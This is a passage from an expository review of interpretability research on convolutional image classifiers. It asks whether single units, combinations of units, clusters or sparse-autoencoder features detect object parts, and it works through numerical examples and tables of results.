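Every local peak in a unit's activation map counts as a detection, and the height of the peak is its score. The unit's receptive field makes a poor box for the detection because in conv5 it covers most of the object, and it is always square, while legs are tall and narrow. For each pair of unit and part, the researchers therefore fitted a linear function that predicts the position and size of the part's box from the centre of the receptive field and the values in the 3×3 block around the peak. A detection is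 correct if its predicted box has an IoU of at least 0.4 with the box of a real part.

The researchers ranked all detections by score and calculated the average precision (AP), which is high when a unit finds most instances of the part with few mistakes. Suppose there are four cat heads, and the unit's four highest-scoring detections are right, right, wrong and right, after which it finds no more heads. Its precision is 1 at the first and second heads, and 0.75 at the third, because three of its four detections so far are right. The fourth head counts as zero because the unit never finds it. The AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 69 per cent.

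The best conv5 unit for each part had a mean AP of 6.1 per cent without the box prediction and 19.0 per cent with it.

### Choosing combinations of units

Different units may detect different instances of a part, such as wheels seen from the front and wheels seen from the side, so the researchers also looked for the best combination of units for each part. A combination's detections are all the detections of its units put together. With 256 units, there are far too many combinations to try them all, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm.

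The algorithm represents each combination as a string of 256 zeros and ones, where a one means the unit is included. It starts with 200 random strings, which contain about five units on average. It favours the strings with the highest AP, mixes pairs of them, changes some digits at random, and repeats this for 100 generations.

The resulting combinations had a mean AP of 24.2 per cent in conv5. Combining the same number of units with the highest individual AP gave 18.8 per cent, slightly less than the best single unit, because the top units tend to detect the same instances and their false positives add up. Combining all 256 units gave 9.2 per cent.

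The table shows the results for some of the parts, rounded to whole percentages.

| Part | Best conv1 unit | Best conv5 unit | Best conv5 combination | Units in the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle body | 73 | 81 | 87 | 25 |
| Horse torso | 49 | 65 | 72 | 29 |
| Person head | 7 | 58 | 58 | 1 |
| Bicycle wheel | 14 | 57 | 63 | 16 |
| Cat head | 17 | 54 | 59 | 10 |
| Cow head | 13 | 25 | 42 | 34 |
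| Horse leg | 6 | 23 | 33 | 14 |
| Cat ear | 2 | 18 | 20 | 10 |
| Cat eye | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Person foot | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues count a part as emerging in the network if the best conv5 combination has an AP above 30 per cent, and 34 of the 105 parts meet this standard. The number rises to 71 if a combination only has to find more than half of the instances, however many false positives it produces.

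Some of the 34 parts, such as cow heads and horse legs, qualify only because the test allows combinations of units. For human heads, though, a single unit does as well as any combination the algorithm found.

### Large parts do better, partly for the wrong reason

Parts that take up more of their object tend to have a higher AP, with a correlation of 0.7. The main exceptions are wheels and human heads, which take up only about a fifth of the object but reach an AP of around 60 per cent. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute this to how much these parts help the network recognise the object.

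Some of the advantage of large parts probably comes from the test itself. One conv1 unit has an AP of 73 per cent for bottle bodies, even though conv1 units respond to simple edges and colours and can't recognise a bottle. The network's input is only the area around the bottle, and the body fills most of it, so the fitted function can predict a good box from almost any peak. The researchers confirm that without the box prediction, conv1 units have an AP of zero for large parts like torsos. A high AP in conv5 is therefore much more informative for heads and wheels, where conv1 does badly, than for torsos and bottle bodies.

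For most parts, the AP of the best single unit rises with depth, but for cat eyes it peaks at 10.8 per cent in conv3 and falls to 4.3 per cent by conv5. This fits the InceptionV1 research, which found eye units as early as mixed3a. A later unit that responds to the whole head is less likely to fire exactly where the eyes are. A study of the last convolutional layer alone will therefore underestimate how well a network can find small parts.

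### Training on objects, images and scenes

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues repeated the test with several other networks. The table gives the mean AP of the best combinations in AlexNet's conv3 to conv5 and in the last layer of each corresponding block in VGG-16.

| Network | Training | Third layer or block | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet classes, then object detection | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
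| AlexNet | ImageNet classes only | 20.0 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
| AlexNet | Scenes only | 17.5 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| AlexNet | Object detection only | 14.5 | 16.2 | 18.2 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet classes, then object detection | 12.9 | 21.5 | 26.1 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet classes only | 12.4 | 19.6 | 22.1 |

The ordinary ImageNet classifier does almost as well as the network trained further on object detection, so the results apply, at least roughly, to classifiers trained with only class labels. The scene network does worse and hardly improves from conv3 to conv5. The network trained only on object detection also does poorly, probably because its training set was too small.

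Units in the third block of VGG-16 match parts poorly because six more convolutional layers follow it, and part detectors can form in those later layers. When trained only on ImageNet classes, VGG-16 does no better in its last layer than the corresponding AlexNet, so a deeper network does not automatically have better part detectors.

Network Dissection found more matches in networks trained on scenes, whereas the scene network does worse here. The two results are compatible because Network Dissection counts matches to all kinds of concepts, and in the last layers of scene networks most of these are objects rather than parts. A network needs to detect the oven to recognise a kitchen, but detecting the oven's door handle helps little.

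### Asking annotators about every unit

PASCAL-Part leaves out many parts, such as a car's door handles, so a unit could respond to a part that the test doesn't cover. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore also asked two expert annotators to look at all 256 conv5 units. For each unit and each of the 16 kinds of object (4,096 combinations), an annotator saw the ten pictures of that object that activated the unit most strongly, with the active areas highlighted. The annotator then decided whether at least seven of the ten showed the same thing and, if so, what it was. On the one kind of object that both annotators judged, they chose the same type of answer 79 per cent of the time.

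For an average kind of object, 18 units (7 per cent) responded to one of its parts. Another 3 per cent responded to backgrounds such as grass or road, and 10 per cent to other things, mostly colours and textures but also pieces of parts and groups of parts. About 78 per cent did not respond to anything the annotators could identify.

The 78 per cent figure is an average over kinds of object, so it doesn't mean that 78 per cent of units are meaningless. A unit that responds perfectly to cat ears will usually count as responding to nothing when the annotator looks at its ten best pictures of buses. With 18 part units for each of 16 kinds of object, there are 288 matches between units and kinds of object, which is more than the number of units, so in principle every unit could respond to a part of something. The real share must be lower, since some units respond to wheels or legs on several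 kinds of object, but how much lower can't be worked out from the averages alone.

The annotators recognised 59 of the 105 PASCAL-Part parts, compared with the 34 that passed the AP test. They also named 29 parts that the data set lacks, including bicycle spokes, car grills and dogs' foreheads. Ten of the 34 parts were missing from their answers. Four of these were animal torsos, which people preferred to call "back" or "belly", and four were sides of vehicles, such as the left side of a bus, rather than distinct parts.

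Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the gap between 59 and 34 to how the two tests select evidence. The annotators saw only ten strong responses, while the AP test included every instance of the part and every false positive. Earlier researchers also judged by a few strong responses. They may also have looked at an unusually good sample of units, because 40 per cent of the units most important for recognising a kind of object responded to one of its parts, compared with 7 per cent of all units.

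### Why the two studies leave different impressions

The contrast is sharpest for the conv5 layer of AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues report that 194 of 256 units (76 per cent) have a description that people accept, while Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues could find nothing in 78 per cent. The networks were trained differently, but most of the difference probably comes from what each study asked. The first study chose the images that each unit responded to most strongly from a whole collection, and accepted any description, including colours and whole objects. The second chose images of one kind of object at a time, even when the unit hardly responded to that object.

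The two studies also report their counts differently. Network Dissection gives the number of concepts that at least one unit matches, but not the number that could have been matched. As a share of the parts tested, its results are lower. Units in conv5_3 of VGG-16 matched 22 of 1,452 possible parts, or 1.5 per cent, compared with 34 of 105, or 32 per cent, for Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues. This comparison is unfair to Network Dissection, because its list is full of obscure parts and halves of objects, and each unit can have only one label. A unit for cat heads does not count towards the number of parts if it overlaps slightly better with "cat" than with "head". Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tested every part separately, so a better match with a whole object did not rule out a part.

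The AP test is stricter than Network Dissection about the quality of a match. A unit that passes dissection with an IoU of 0.04 could easily fail to reach an AP of 30 per cent. In other ways the AP test is much more lenient. It corrects the boxes, allows combinations of units, and ignores everything outside the object. Network Dissection does none of this, so a head unit that also fires on footballs gets a lower IoU.

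Two thirds of the parts fail the AP test even though it favors the units heavily. This is fairly strong evidence that most named parts have no good detector in AlexNet's conv5. The evidence is weaker for small parts like eyes, which an earlier layer may represent better, and it provides little information about newer networks.

### Labels that combine several concepts

A single word is a poor label for a unit that responds to several things, so *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extends Network Dissection to formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The score is still the IoU, measured between the unit's region and the pixels that satisfy the formula.

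For example, a unit might respond to both wheels and legs. If its region covers 1 per cent of the pixels, wheels and legs cover 2 per cent each, and 40 per cent of the region lies on each of them, the IoU with wheels alone is 0.4 / (1 + 2 − 0.4), or 0.15. For "wheel OR leg" it is 0.8 / (1 + 4 − 0.8), or 0.19, so the method selects the formula. Network Dissection would have labelled the same unit either a wheel detector or a leg detector, leaving out the other part it responds to.

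There are too many formulas to test them all. Broden's 1,197 concepts and three ways to add a concept (AND, OR and AND NOT) give over 15 billion formulas of three concepts, counting different orders separately. Mu and Andreas therefore use a beam search, which extends only the ten best formulas at each length, so each step tests about 36,000 formulas.

A longer formula can score higher without being a better explanation. In the search that *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) describes, shorter formulas remain candidates, so allowing more concepts can only raise the best score or leave it unchanged. Even a small overlap can raise it. If a formula has an IoU of 0.15, adding "OR" and a new concept that doesn't overlap with the old ones improves the score as soon as the unit's region covers more than about 13 per cent of that concept. A formula can therefore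 include concepts that the unit's region overlaps only occasionally. *Detection Accuracy* proposes a separate measure for evaluating the formulas instead of relying on the IoU alone.

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) addresses another weakness, that a single high threshold leaves out most of a unit's activity, by computing formulas for several ranges of the unit's output. A unit could then have the label "head" for its highest outputs and "fur OR carpet" for moderate ones, in which case "head detector" would describe only part of its behavior.

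Beam search can also miss the best formula if that formula begins with a concept that scores poorly on its own. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) describes a search that always finds the best formula, though only among those it can build from the available concepts. It calculates an upper limit on the IoU that a group of formulas could reach, and discards the group if the limit is below the best score so far. The limit on a unit's score for small parts, given by the sizes of the two regions, is a crude example of the same idea.

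### Labels in ordinary language

*CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating textual explanations of units, points out that matching units to formulas or single concepts requires pictures with outlined concepts. A vision-language model, which learns from pictures together with text, can instead describe in free-form text what a unit's strongest images have in common. Its descriptions can include things like whiskers that no data set has outlined.

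Such a description has the same weakness as human annotators' descriptions if it is based only on the images that activate the unit most strongly. Checking it requires showing the network new images, some that fit the description and some that don't, and counting how often the unit fires on each group.

A unit can respond most strongly to something other than what people see in the images generated for it. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, volunteers looked at sets of images that an algorithm had optimised for units in AlexNet, and said whether each set had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 per cent of them said yes for only 4.3 per cent of conv5 units. They mostly agreed on what to call it, but their answer matched the class of the unit's most activating photograph only about a third of the time. For unit 183, everyone saw an object, and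 the label was "dogs". The most activating photograph was of a dog, a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

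## Is a part represented by one unit or by a combination?

At each position of an image, a layer with K units outputs K numbers, one from each activation map. Together they form the activation vector y(p) for that position. A list of K weights v defines a direction in the space of all such vectors, and the weighted sum

v · y(p) = Σ vₖ · yₖ(p)

measures how strongly the layer responds in that direction at p. A single unit is the direction in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

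Some researchers treat units as the natural elements of a layer. If they are right, studying the units one by one will eventually reveal everything the layer represents, including heads and wheels. Others think the natural elements are directions, and that the direction for a part only sometimes coincides with a unit. Olah and colleagues define a feature as a direction, although they mostly study single units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal ImageNet classifier in which each unit would fire only for one visual feature, such as the colour red.

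Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, argue that a network must represent at least some concepts by combinations of units, because it has far fewer units than concepts it may need. AlexNet's conv5, for example, has 256 units, while the Broden collection used for Network Dissection has 1,197 concepts. The argument isn't decisive, because a classifier may not need most of those concepts.

### The rotation test

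According to Bau and colleagues, another group of researchers concluded in 2013 that random weighted sums of units were just as interpretable as the units themselves. If so, almost any weighted sum would match something, and labeling a unit "head" would not show that the unit was special.

Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on scenes. They multiplied the activation vector y at every position by a random 256×256 rotation matrix Q, which turns the space of activation vectors without stretching it. They then ran Network Dissection on the 256 entries of the result, r = Q · y, as if these were units. The number of different concepts matched by at least one entry fell by 80 per cent. A partial rotation reduced the number less.

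Rotating the conv5 activations by an orthogonal matrix Q removes no information. If r is the rotated activations and g is the layers after conv5, computing g(Qᵀr) undoes the rotation and produces exactly the same outputs as the original network. A layer can therefore support the same classifications whether or not its units match named concepts.

The result is good evidence that the units are not just any set of directions, but much weaker evidence that they are the best ones. If conv5 represented heads by four equally weighted units, the head direction would have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each. After a random rotation, even the closest of the 256 new axes would typically have a similarity of only about 0.2. Rotation would therefore probably reduce the number of matches even though no single unit represented heads. Bau and colleagues expect a concept to align with several units in many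 cases.

Units are probably special partly because the ReLU acts on each one separately, and so treats the unit axes differently from other directions. Training also matters. Batch normalisation reduced the number of matches in Bau and colleagues' experiments. They suspect that it makes it easy for the axes to rotate during training, which would have much the same effect as their random rotation.

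### Linear probes and Net2Vec

A linear probe uses learned weights instead of random ones. Researchers leave the classifier unchanged and fit the weights so that the sum is high where a chosen concept is present. Fong and Vedaldi did this for the concepts in Broden, mainly with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each concept, they computed

M(p) = σ( Σ wₖ · 1[yₖ(p) > Tₖ] ),

where Tₖ is a high threshold for unit k, set as in Network Dissection, 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A position counts as part of the concept if M(p) is above ½, which means that the weighted sum is positive.

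Negative weights help to remove false positives. Suppose a head probe has a weight of 2 on a snout unit, 1 on a fur unit and −2 on a leg unit. Where the snout and fur units fire, the sum is 3 and the probe labels the position as head. Where the fur and leg units fire, the sum is −1 and it doesn't. Fur on the animal's back gives a sum of 1, so the probe will still wrongly label it as head unless another unit with a negative weight fires there.

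Fong and Vedaldi fitted the weights on one set of pictures and tested them on another. They also used the first set to choose the best single unit for each concept. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as that unit.

| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the concept | 92% | 87% | 84% | 82% | 76% |
| Deciding whether a picture contains it | 88% | 90% | 85% | 88% | 88% |

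A combination has a built-in advantage over a single unit because it can match that unit's result by putting all its weight on it. With enough data and good training, the combination should almost never do worse. Most of the cases where it did worse involved too little data or very small objects. In conv5, the combination was worse at the second task for 133 concepts, and 103 of these appeared in at most 20 training pictures.

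Fong and Vedaldi tested how many units a concept needs by keeping only the units with the largest weights, positive or negative, and fitting the weights again. On average, conv5 outlined parts best with 8 units, whole objects with 16, and colours with 128. For most kinds of concept, performance at deciding whether a picture contains the concept stopped improving by about 50 units. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses the 16-unit version of this method as one of its baselines.

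Eight units per part is only a rough estimate. Accuracy on parts fell when the probe used more units, although setting the extra weights to zero would have prevented the drop. Fong and Vedaldi attribute it to unstable training, since parts are small and hard to outline. With a better way of fitting the weights, using more than eight units might improve accuracy.

Single units still matter in these combinations. For 82 per cent of the concepts in conv5, how well a unit outlined the concept alone correlated significantly with its positive weight in the combination. So if one unit detects heads well, it probably contributes a lot to the combination for heads. But units also contribute to several concepts. Unit 66 of conv5, for example, seems to respond to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

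Combinations also worked on more ordinary pictures. For many pictures of dogs, the best single unit had an IoU of zero, often because its output never reached the threshold. Among pictures with an IoU above zero, the combination gave recognisable outlines for most, even near the bottom of the range, while the single unit did so only near the top.

Training with class labels seems to concentrate concepts in fewer units. Combining units improved scores five- to sixfold in networks trained without labels, compared with two- to fourfold in ordinary classifiers.

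A probe may also detect something other than the concept it was trained on. The weights for outlining wheels have a cosine similarity of 0.86 with those for outlining bicycles. Wheels take up much of a bicycle, so a probe could get a decent score for wheels by responding to whole bicycles. Comparing the weights of related concepts is an easy way to notice this problem.

### Information that the network may not use

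*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), a review that mostly covers language models, repeats the long-standing objection that finding information in a layer with a probe does not explain how the network uses it to produce an answer. Researchers choose the probe's weights, and the procedure does not check whether any unit in the next layer has similar weights.

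In Net2Vec, combinations of conv1 units did at least as well as the best single unit for 92 per cent of the concepts, the highest share of any layer. Conv1 units respond to edges and colours, and several of these together probably allow a slightly better guess at where a wheel is than one does. The result therefore doesn't show that conv1 represents wheels as combinations of units.

The same objection applies to single units, but the risk is greater for probes, because 256 adjustable weights make it much easier to construct a detector that the network itself doesn't have. Restricting the probe to a few units reduces this risk, as does choosing the directions without part labels.

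### Clusters of activation vectors

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, took this approach with VGG-16 and six kinds of vehicle. They showed the network pictures of one kind, such as cars, and collected activation vectors from many positions. Then they grouped similar vectors with K-means clustering, which assigns each vector to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. In the fourth block, merging some groups left 176 for cars and up to 257 for the other vehicles. They call these groups visual concepts.

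A visual concept detects its part wherever the activation vector is close enough to the group's centre. This is closely related to a weighted sum. Wang and colleagues first divided each activation vector by its length, and for a vector ŷ of length 1 and a centre c,

‖ŷ − c‖² = 1 + ‖c‖² − 2 c · ŷ.

The first two terms are constant for a given centre, so the distance is small exactly when c · ŷ is large. A visual concept is therefore also a direction, and its weights are the entries of the centre.

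With 512 groups, dividing each activation vector by its length raised the mean average precision (AP) of the visual concepts for cars from 35 to 48 per cent. The best single units had 38 per cent, so the visual concepts did better than them only with this step. Wang and colleagues suggest that the information about parts lies in the vector's direction, not its length.

They tested the visual concepts on keypoints, which are marked places such as a headlight or a bicycle seat, and on a new set of part labels that covers most of each vehicle. For each keypoint or part, they compared the AP of the best visual concept with that of the best single unit. For keypoints, they also trained a linear classifier on labelled examples. The table gives the mean AP in per cent.

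| Vehicle | Keypoints: best unit | Keypoints: best visual concept | Keypoints: trained classifier | Parts: best unit | Parts: best visual concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 38 | 45 | 58 | 36 | 53 |
| Motorbike | 35 | 45 | 56 | 53 | 67 |
| Bus | 42 | 49 | 68 | 43 | 53 |
| Bicycle | 40 | 50 | 57 | 75 | 83 |
| Train | 25 | 30 | 49 | 23 | 39 |
| Aeroplane | 26 | 30 | 53 | 28 | 37 |

Visual concepts did better than single units on average for every vehicle, but not for every part. For the nose of an aeroplane, the best single unit had an average precision of 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for the best visual concept. For car wheels, the single unit had 86 per cent and the visual concept 92 per cent, so one unit was nearly as good as a combination.

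The comparison is somewhat uneven. Each set of visual concepts came from pictures of a single kind of vehicle, while the units were trained to distinguish 1,000 classes. But there were 512 units to choose from and only 176 visual concepts for cars. With 64 groups, the mean AP for car keypoints was 40 per cent, barely above that of the units.

The part labels may also favour clustering. Wang and colleagues defined each part as one visual pattern, sometimes seen from a particular side, and some of their parts combine several ordinary ones, such as a car's windscreen and bonnet. This may partly explain why visual concepts had a larger advantage on car parts (17 percentage points) than on car keypoints (7).

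Most visual concepts matched between one and three parts that look alike, such as the side and front windows of a car, and others matched background such as sky or railway tracks, so visual concepts do not correspond one to one with parts. The researchers roughly estimated that the image patches look alike for about 70 per cent of visual concepts but only about 30 per cent of units.

### Part models with one unit per part

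In *Neural Activation Constellations*, Simon and Rodner (2015) assumed that each unit in the last pooling layer proposes one part, and looked for groups of units whose proposed parts keep a consistent arrangement, as a bird's head, wing and tail do.

To locate a unit's part in a picture, they computed how much each pixel affects the unit's total output and took the pixel with the largest effect. Let μᵢₖ be this location for unit k in picture i, aᵢ a reference point on the object, and dₖ the unit's usual offset from that point. The error

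Eₖ = Σᵢ ‖μᵢₖ − aᵢ − dₖ‖²,

summed over the pictures in which the unit is active, is small if the unit stays in the same place relative to the object. A unit that responds to beaks should have a small error, and one that responds to leaves in the background a large one. Simon and Rodner selected the units with the smallest errors, updated the reference points and offsets, and repeated this until the selection settled. They allowed for different views of the object by giving each view its own set of units.

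They then cropped the picture around the selected places and used the crops to classify 200 bird species. With AlexNet, this raised accuracy from 52.2 to 68.5 per cent. Choosing units at random raised it to 60.3 per cent, so about half of the improvement did not depend on finding units with a consistent arrangement.

The experiment shows that single units are useful for finding informative places on an object. But it doesn't compare these places with outlined parts, so it is only weak evidence that one unit represents one part. Simon and Rodner call this assumption a limitation of their method and suggest that combining units could locate parts more accurately.

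### Polysemantic units and superposition

The polysemantic unit mixed4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its visualisations show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so Olah and colleagues reject the explanation that it detects a property common to all three, such as a similarity between eyes and headlights.

Polysemantic units make it hard to understand a network from its weights. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 possible pairs of meanings.

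Olah and colleagues think such units result from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. This is possible because an n-dimensional space has at most n directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but far more that are nearly perpendicular.

Four units, for example, can represent six features if each feature activates a different pair of units.

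| Feature | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car front | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat leg | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Teapot | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tree | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Boat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Unit A looks much like mixed4e:55. If only one feature is present at a time, a unit in the next layer can still detect cat faces by computing max(0, A + B − C − D − 1), which equals 1 for a cat face and 0 for each of the other features.

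This scheme fails when certain features appear together. A cat face and a boat together set all four units to 1, and so do a car front and a tree. The next layer receives the same input in both cases, and the formula gives 0 for the cat face in both. Superposition therefore works best for features that are rare and seldom appear in the same place. InceptionV1 spreads a car feature over units for dogs, which fits this pattern because cars and dogs rarely appear together.

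Polysemantic units can arise without superposition, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways this can happen. A layer may have no more features than units and represent them in directions that are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the units. For instance, if one unit computes cat face plus car front and another computes cat face minus car front, both are polysemantic even though two units are enough for two features. A network could also represent features non-linearly, or build up its representation without separate features. A linear method might miss features in these last two cases.

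### Sparse autoencoders

To find features in superposition, researchers need a method that doesn't require them to know the features in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. It first computes an activation for each feature i,

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ),

and then rebuilds the vector as

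x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Training adjusts the weights eᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the constants b and cᵢ to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt vector. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the features' activations and so keeps most of them at zero. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

In the four-unit example, a cat face produces the vector (1, 1, 0, 0). The autoencoder could represent it as 1 times unit A plus 1 times unit B, with a penalty of 2λ. Or it could use one direction of length 1 that weights A and B equally, with an activation of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both rebuild the vector perfectly, but the single direction has the lower penalty, so training favours it. For the same reason, training also favours a single direction for two things that almost always appear together, such as a collar and its tag, even if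 the network represents them separately.

### Splitting boundary and curve units

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers, up to mixed3b. She took activation vectors from ten positions in each ImageNet image, favoring positions with large activations, because most positions show background and produce small ones. In mixed3b, she used only the branch with 5×5 filters, which has 96 units. The autoencoder for this branch had 768 features, eight times the number of units.

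One of the features responds to boundaries in general. Its largest weight is on mixed3b:376, one of the boundary detectors described earlier, which prefers boundaries with fur on one side. The autoencoder seems to split this unit into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one with the same orientation. A strong boundary without fur and a weaker one with fur can activate unit 376 equally, so a later layer can separate them only by using the values of the other units in the branch.

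Gorton also tested the features with drawn curves of different orientations and radii, as earlier researchers had done with the units. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to orientations in the gaps between those detectors, where no single unit responded strongly.

The unit mixed3b:359 responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split its activity mainly into three features, one for each curve and a combined feature for both. Gorton suspected that the combined feature was an error in the autoencoder's output, so she trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. As λ rose, the highest activation of the combined feature fell, while those of the two single-curve features grew. This supports her suspicion, but it also shows that the features researchers find depend partly on the λ they choose.

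*Structuring Sparsity*, discussed earlier, gives another reason to be careful about counting features. If all the curve detectors are pieces of one continuous feature for angle, there is no correct number of them. An autoencoder with more features would divide the same range of angles more finely, and any detectors that seemed to be missing would be more samples from that range.

Gorton presents selected examples and doesn't claim to have tested systematically whether features are generally clearer than units. She checks most features with visualisations and photographs from ten bands of activation, and leaves the interpretation to the viewer. She doesn't measure how well the features match outlined boundaries or parts, so we can't compare her results directly with the scores from Net2Vec or the visual concepts.

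### Features across branches

Gorton first trained on one branch at a time to save computing power, assuming that each feature would stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best. Later experiments on all of mixed3b showed that this was often wrong. No feature lay entirely in the 5×5 branch. The most concentrated feature had about 80 per cent of its positive weight there, some had almost none, and many seemed to spread across branches. The curve features were among the most concentrated. The features found in a single branch are still valid, but training on one branch misses any feature that can be found only by training on the branches together.

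Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended this work to the later middle layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. A k-sparse autoencoder needs no L1 penalty. It keeps only the k largest feature activations, here 32, and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W(x − b) + c), x̂ = Wᵀz + b.

The loss is then just the mean squared error between x and x̂. Using the same weights W for both steps helps avoid dead features, which never activate and are a common problem with ordinary sparse autoencoders. Bozoukov used 16 times as many features as the layer has units.

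The examples include many features for animals and their parts. In mixed4b, features concentrated in the 5×5 branch often respond to animals in a particular pose or place, such as those facing left. In mixed4d and mixed4e, they tend to be specific to a species. Colour features in mixed4d mostly use the 1×1 branch. Bozoukov did not classify all the features, so we can't tell from the study what share of them respond to parts.

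The units of the 5×5 branch contribute 40 to 60 per cent of the norm of the animal-part features in mixed4d, which Bozoukov takes as evidence that the branch specialises in animals. The strength of this evidence depends on how the share was calculated. The branch has 64 of the layer's 528 units. If the share is a ratio of L2 norms, a feature with equal weights on every unit would have a share of √(64/528), or about 35 per cent, so 40 per cent would be only slightly more than an even spread would give.

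## How do later layers combine boundaries and parts into object detectors?

The next layer can use a part only through its weights on the earlier units, whether one unit or several represent that part. Anyone with a copy of the network can look up these weights, but each unit has thousands of them, and people can learn very little from a weight unless they already know what the earlier unit responds to.

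### Reading the weights between two units

The weights from one earlier unit to one later unit form a small grid, often 3×3 or 5×5, with one number for each position in the later unit's window. Activity in the earlier unit at a given position supports the later unit if the number there is positive and suppresses it if the number is negative.

Curve detectors are a simple example. Each curve detector in mixed3b has a 5×5 grid of weights for each of the cruder curve detectors in mixed3a. Olah and colleagues show that when the two units detect curves in the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. So at each point along the later unit's curve, a short piece of curve running in the right direction helps excite it. If the earlier unit detects the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. If its orientation is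 only slightly rotated, the weights are larger on the side of the curve where the two directions match best.

Researchers print a feature visualisation beside each grid to keep track of what the units respond to. *Visualizing Weights* compares these pictures to the variable names someone adds while working out what a compiled program does. If a visualisation is misleading about what a unit responds to, readers will misinterpret every weight connected to that unit.

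### What the readings leave out

The car unit mixed4c:447 takes input from all 512 units of mixed4b through a 5×5 window, which makes 12,800 weights. These are not the numbers that training adjusted. In Szegedy and colleagues' design, 1×1 filters first squeeze the 512 maps into 24, and the 5×5 filters work on those. Such narrow bottleneck layers are often polysemantic, so researchers prefer to skip them. They multiply the two sets of weights together,

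wₖ(i, d) = Σⱼ vₖⱼ(d) · uⱼᵢ,

where uⱼᵢ is the weight from input unit i to bottleneck channel j, and vₖⱼ(d) is the weight from that channel to unit k at offset d. The results are called expanded weights.

Leaving out the ReLU on the bottleneck channels can be misleading. For example, if a wheel unit has a weight of −1 on a channel and the channel has a weight of −2 on the car unit, the expanded weight is +2, so wheels seem to support the car unit. If fur has already raised the channel to 3, a wheel value of 1 lowers it to 2, and the car unit's sum rises by 2. But if the channel is already at zero, the wheel has no effect because it can't lower the channel further.

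The error can be much worse when researchers skip a whole layer. The boundary unit mixed3b:345 adds up high-low frequency detectors for both directions, so it responds to a change in texture whichever side is finer. Expanded weights leave out the ReLUs, so the two directions cancel. In *Visualizing Weights*, conv2d2:89 strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors that feed unit 345, but the expanded weights from conv2d2:89 to unit 345 almost vanish. Anyone who relied on them would conclude that fine texture has no effect on the boundary unit. The article suggests calculating the gradient for particular images instead, or finding the largest gradient any image can produce, but it develops neither method.

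Each unit has a long tail of small weights, so researchers also look mostly at the largest ones and drop the rest. The small weights could still matter together. A hundred inputs with a weight of 0.05 and a value of 2 add 10 to the sum, as much as one input with a weight of 2 and a value of 5. *Visualizing Weights* says it is unknown how much of a unit's behaviour depends on this tail, and suggests that the tail may contain something important in polysemantic units.

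### Windows above wheels

Olah and colleagues identify three mixed4b units as the main inputs to the car unit: mixed4b:237 for windows, mixed4b:373 for wheels and mixed4b:491 for car bodies. Windows raise the car unit's activation when they appear at the top of its receptive field, and wheels do so at the bottom. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes these three as the mixed4b units with the largest weights to the car unit. Selecting units by weight and then finding that they detect car parts is stronger evidence than searching the layer for car parts, since a search of its 512 units would probably find a few whether or not the car unit relied on them.

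To see how this arrangement distinguishes a car from its pieces, suppose the convolution window has only a top and a bottom half. The weights and bias here are invented. Car windows have a weight of +1 at the top and −1 at the bottom, wheels have −1 at the top and +1 at the bottom, and the car body has 0 at the top and +1 at the bottom. The bias is −5.

| Picture | Windows, top | Windows, bottom | Wheels, top | Wheels, bottom | Body, bottom | Sum with bias | Output |
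|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright car | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Inverted car | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −13 | 0 |
| House window alone | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Office building with rows of large windows | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
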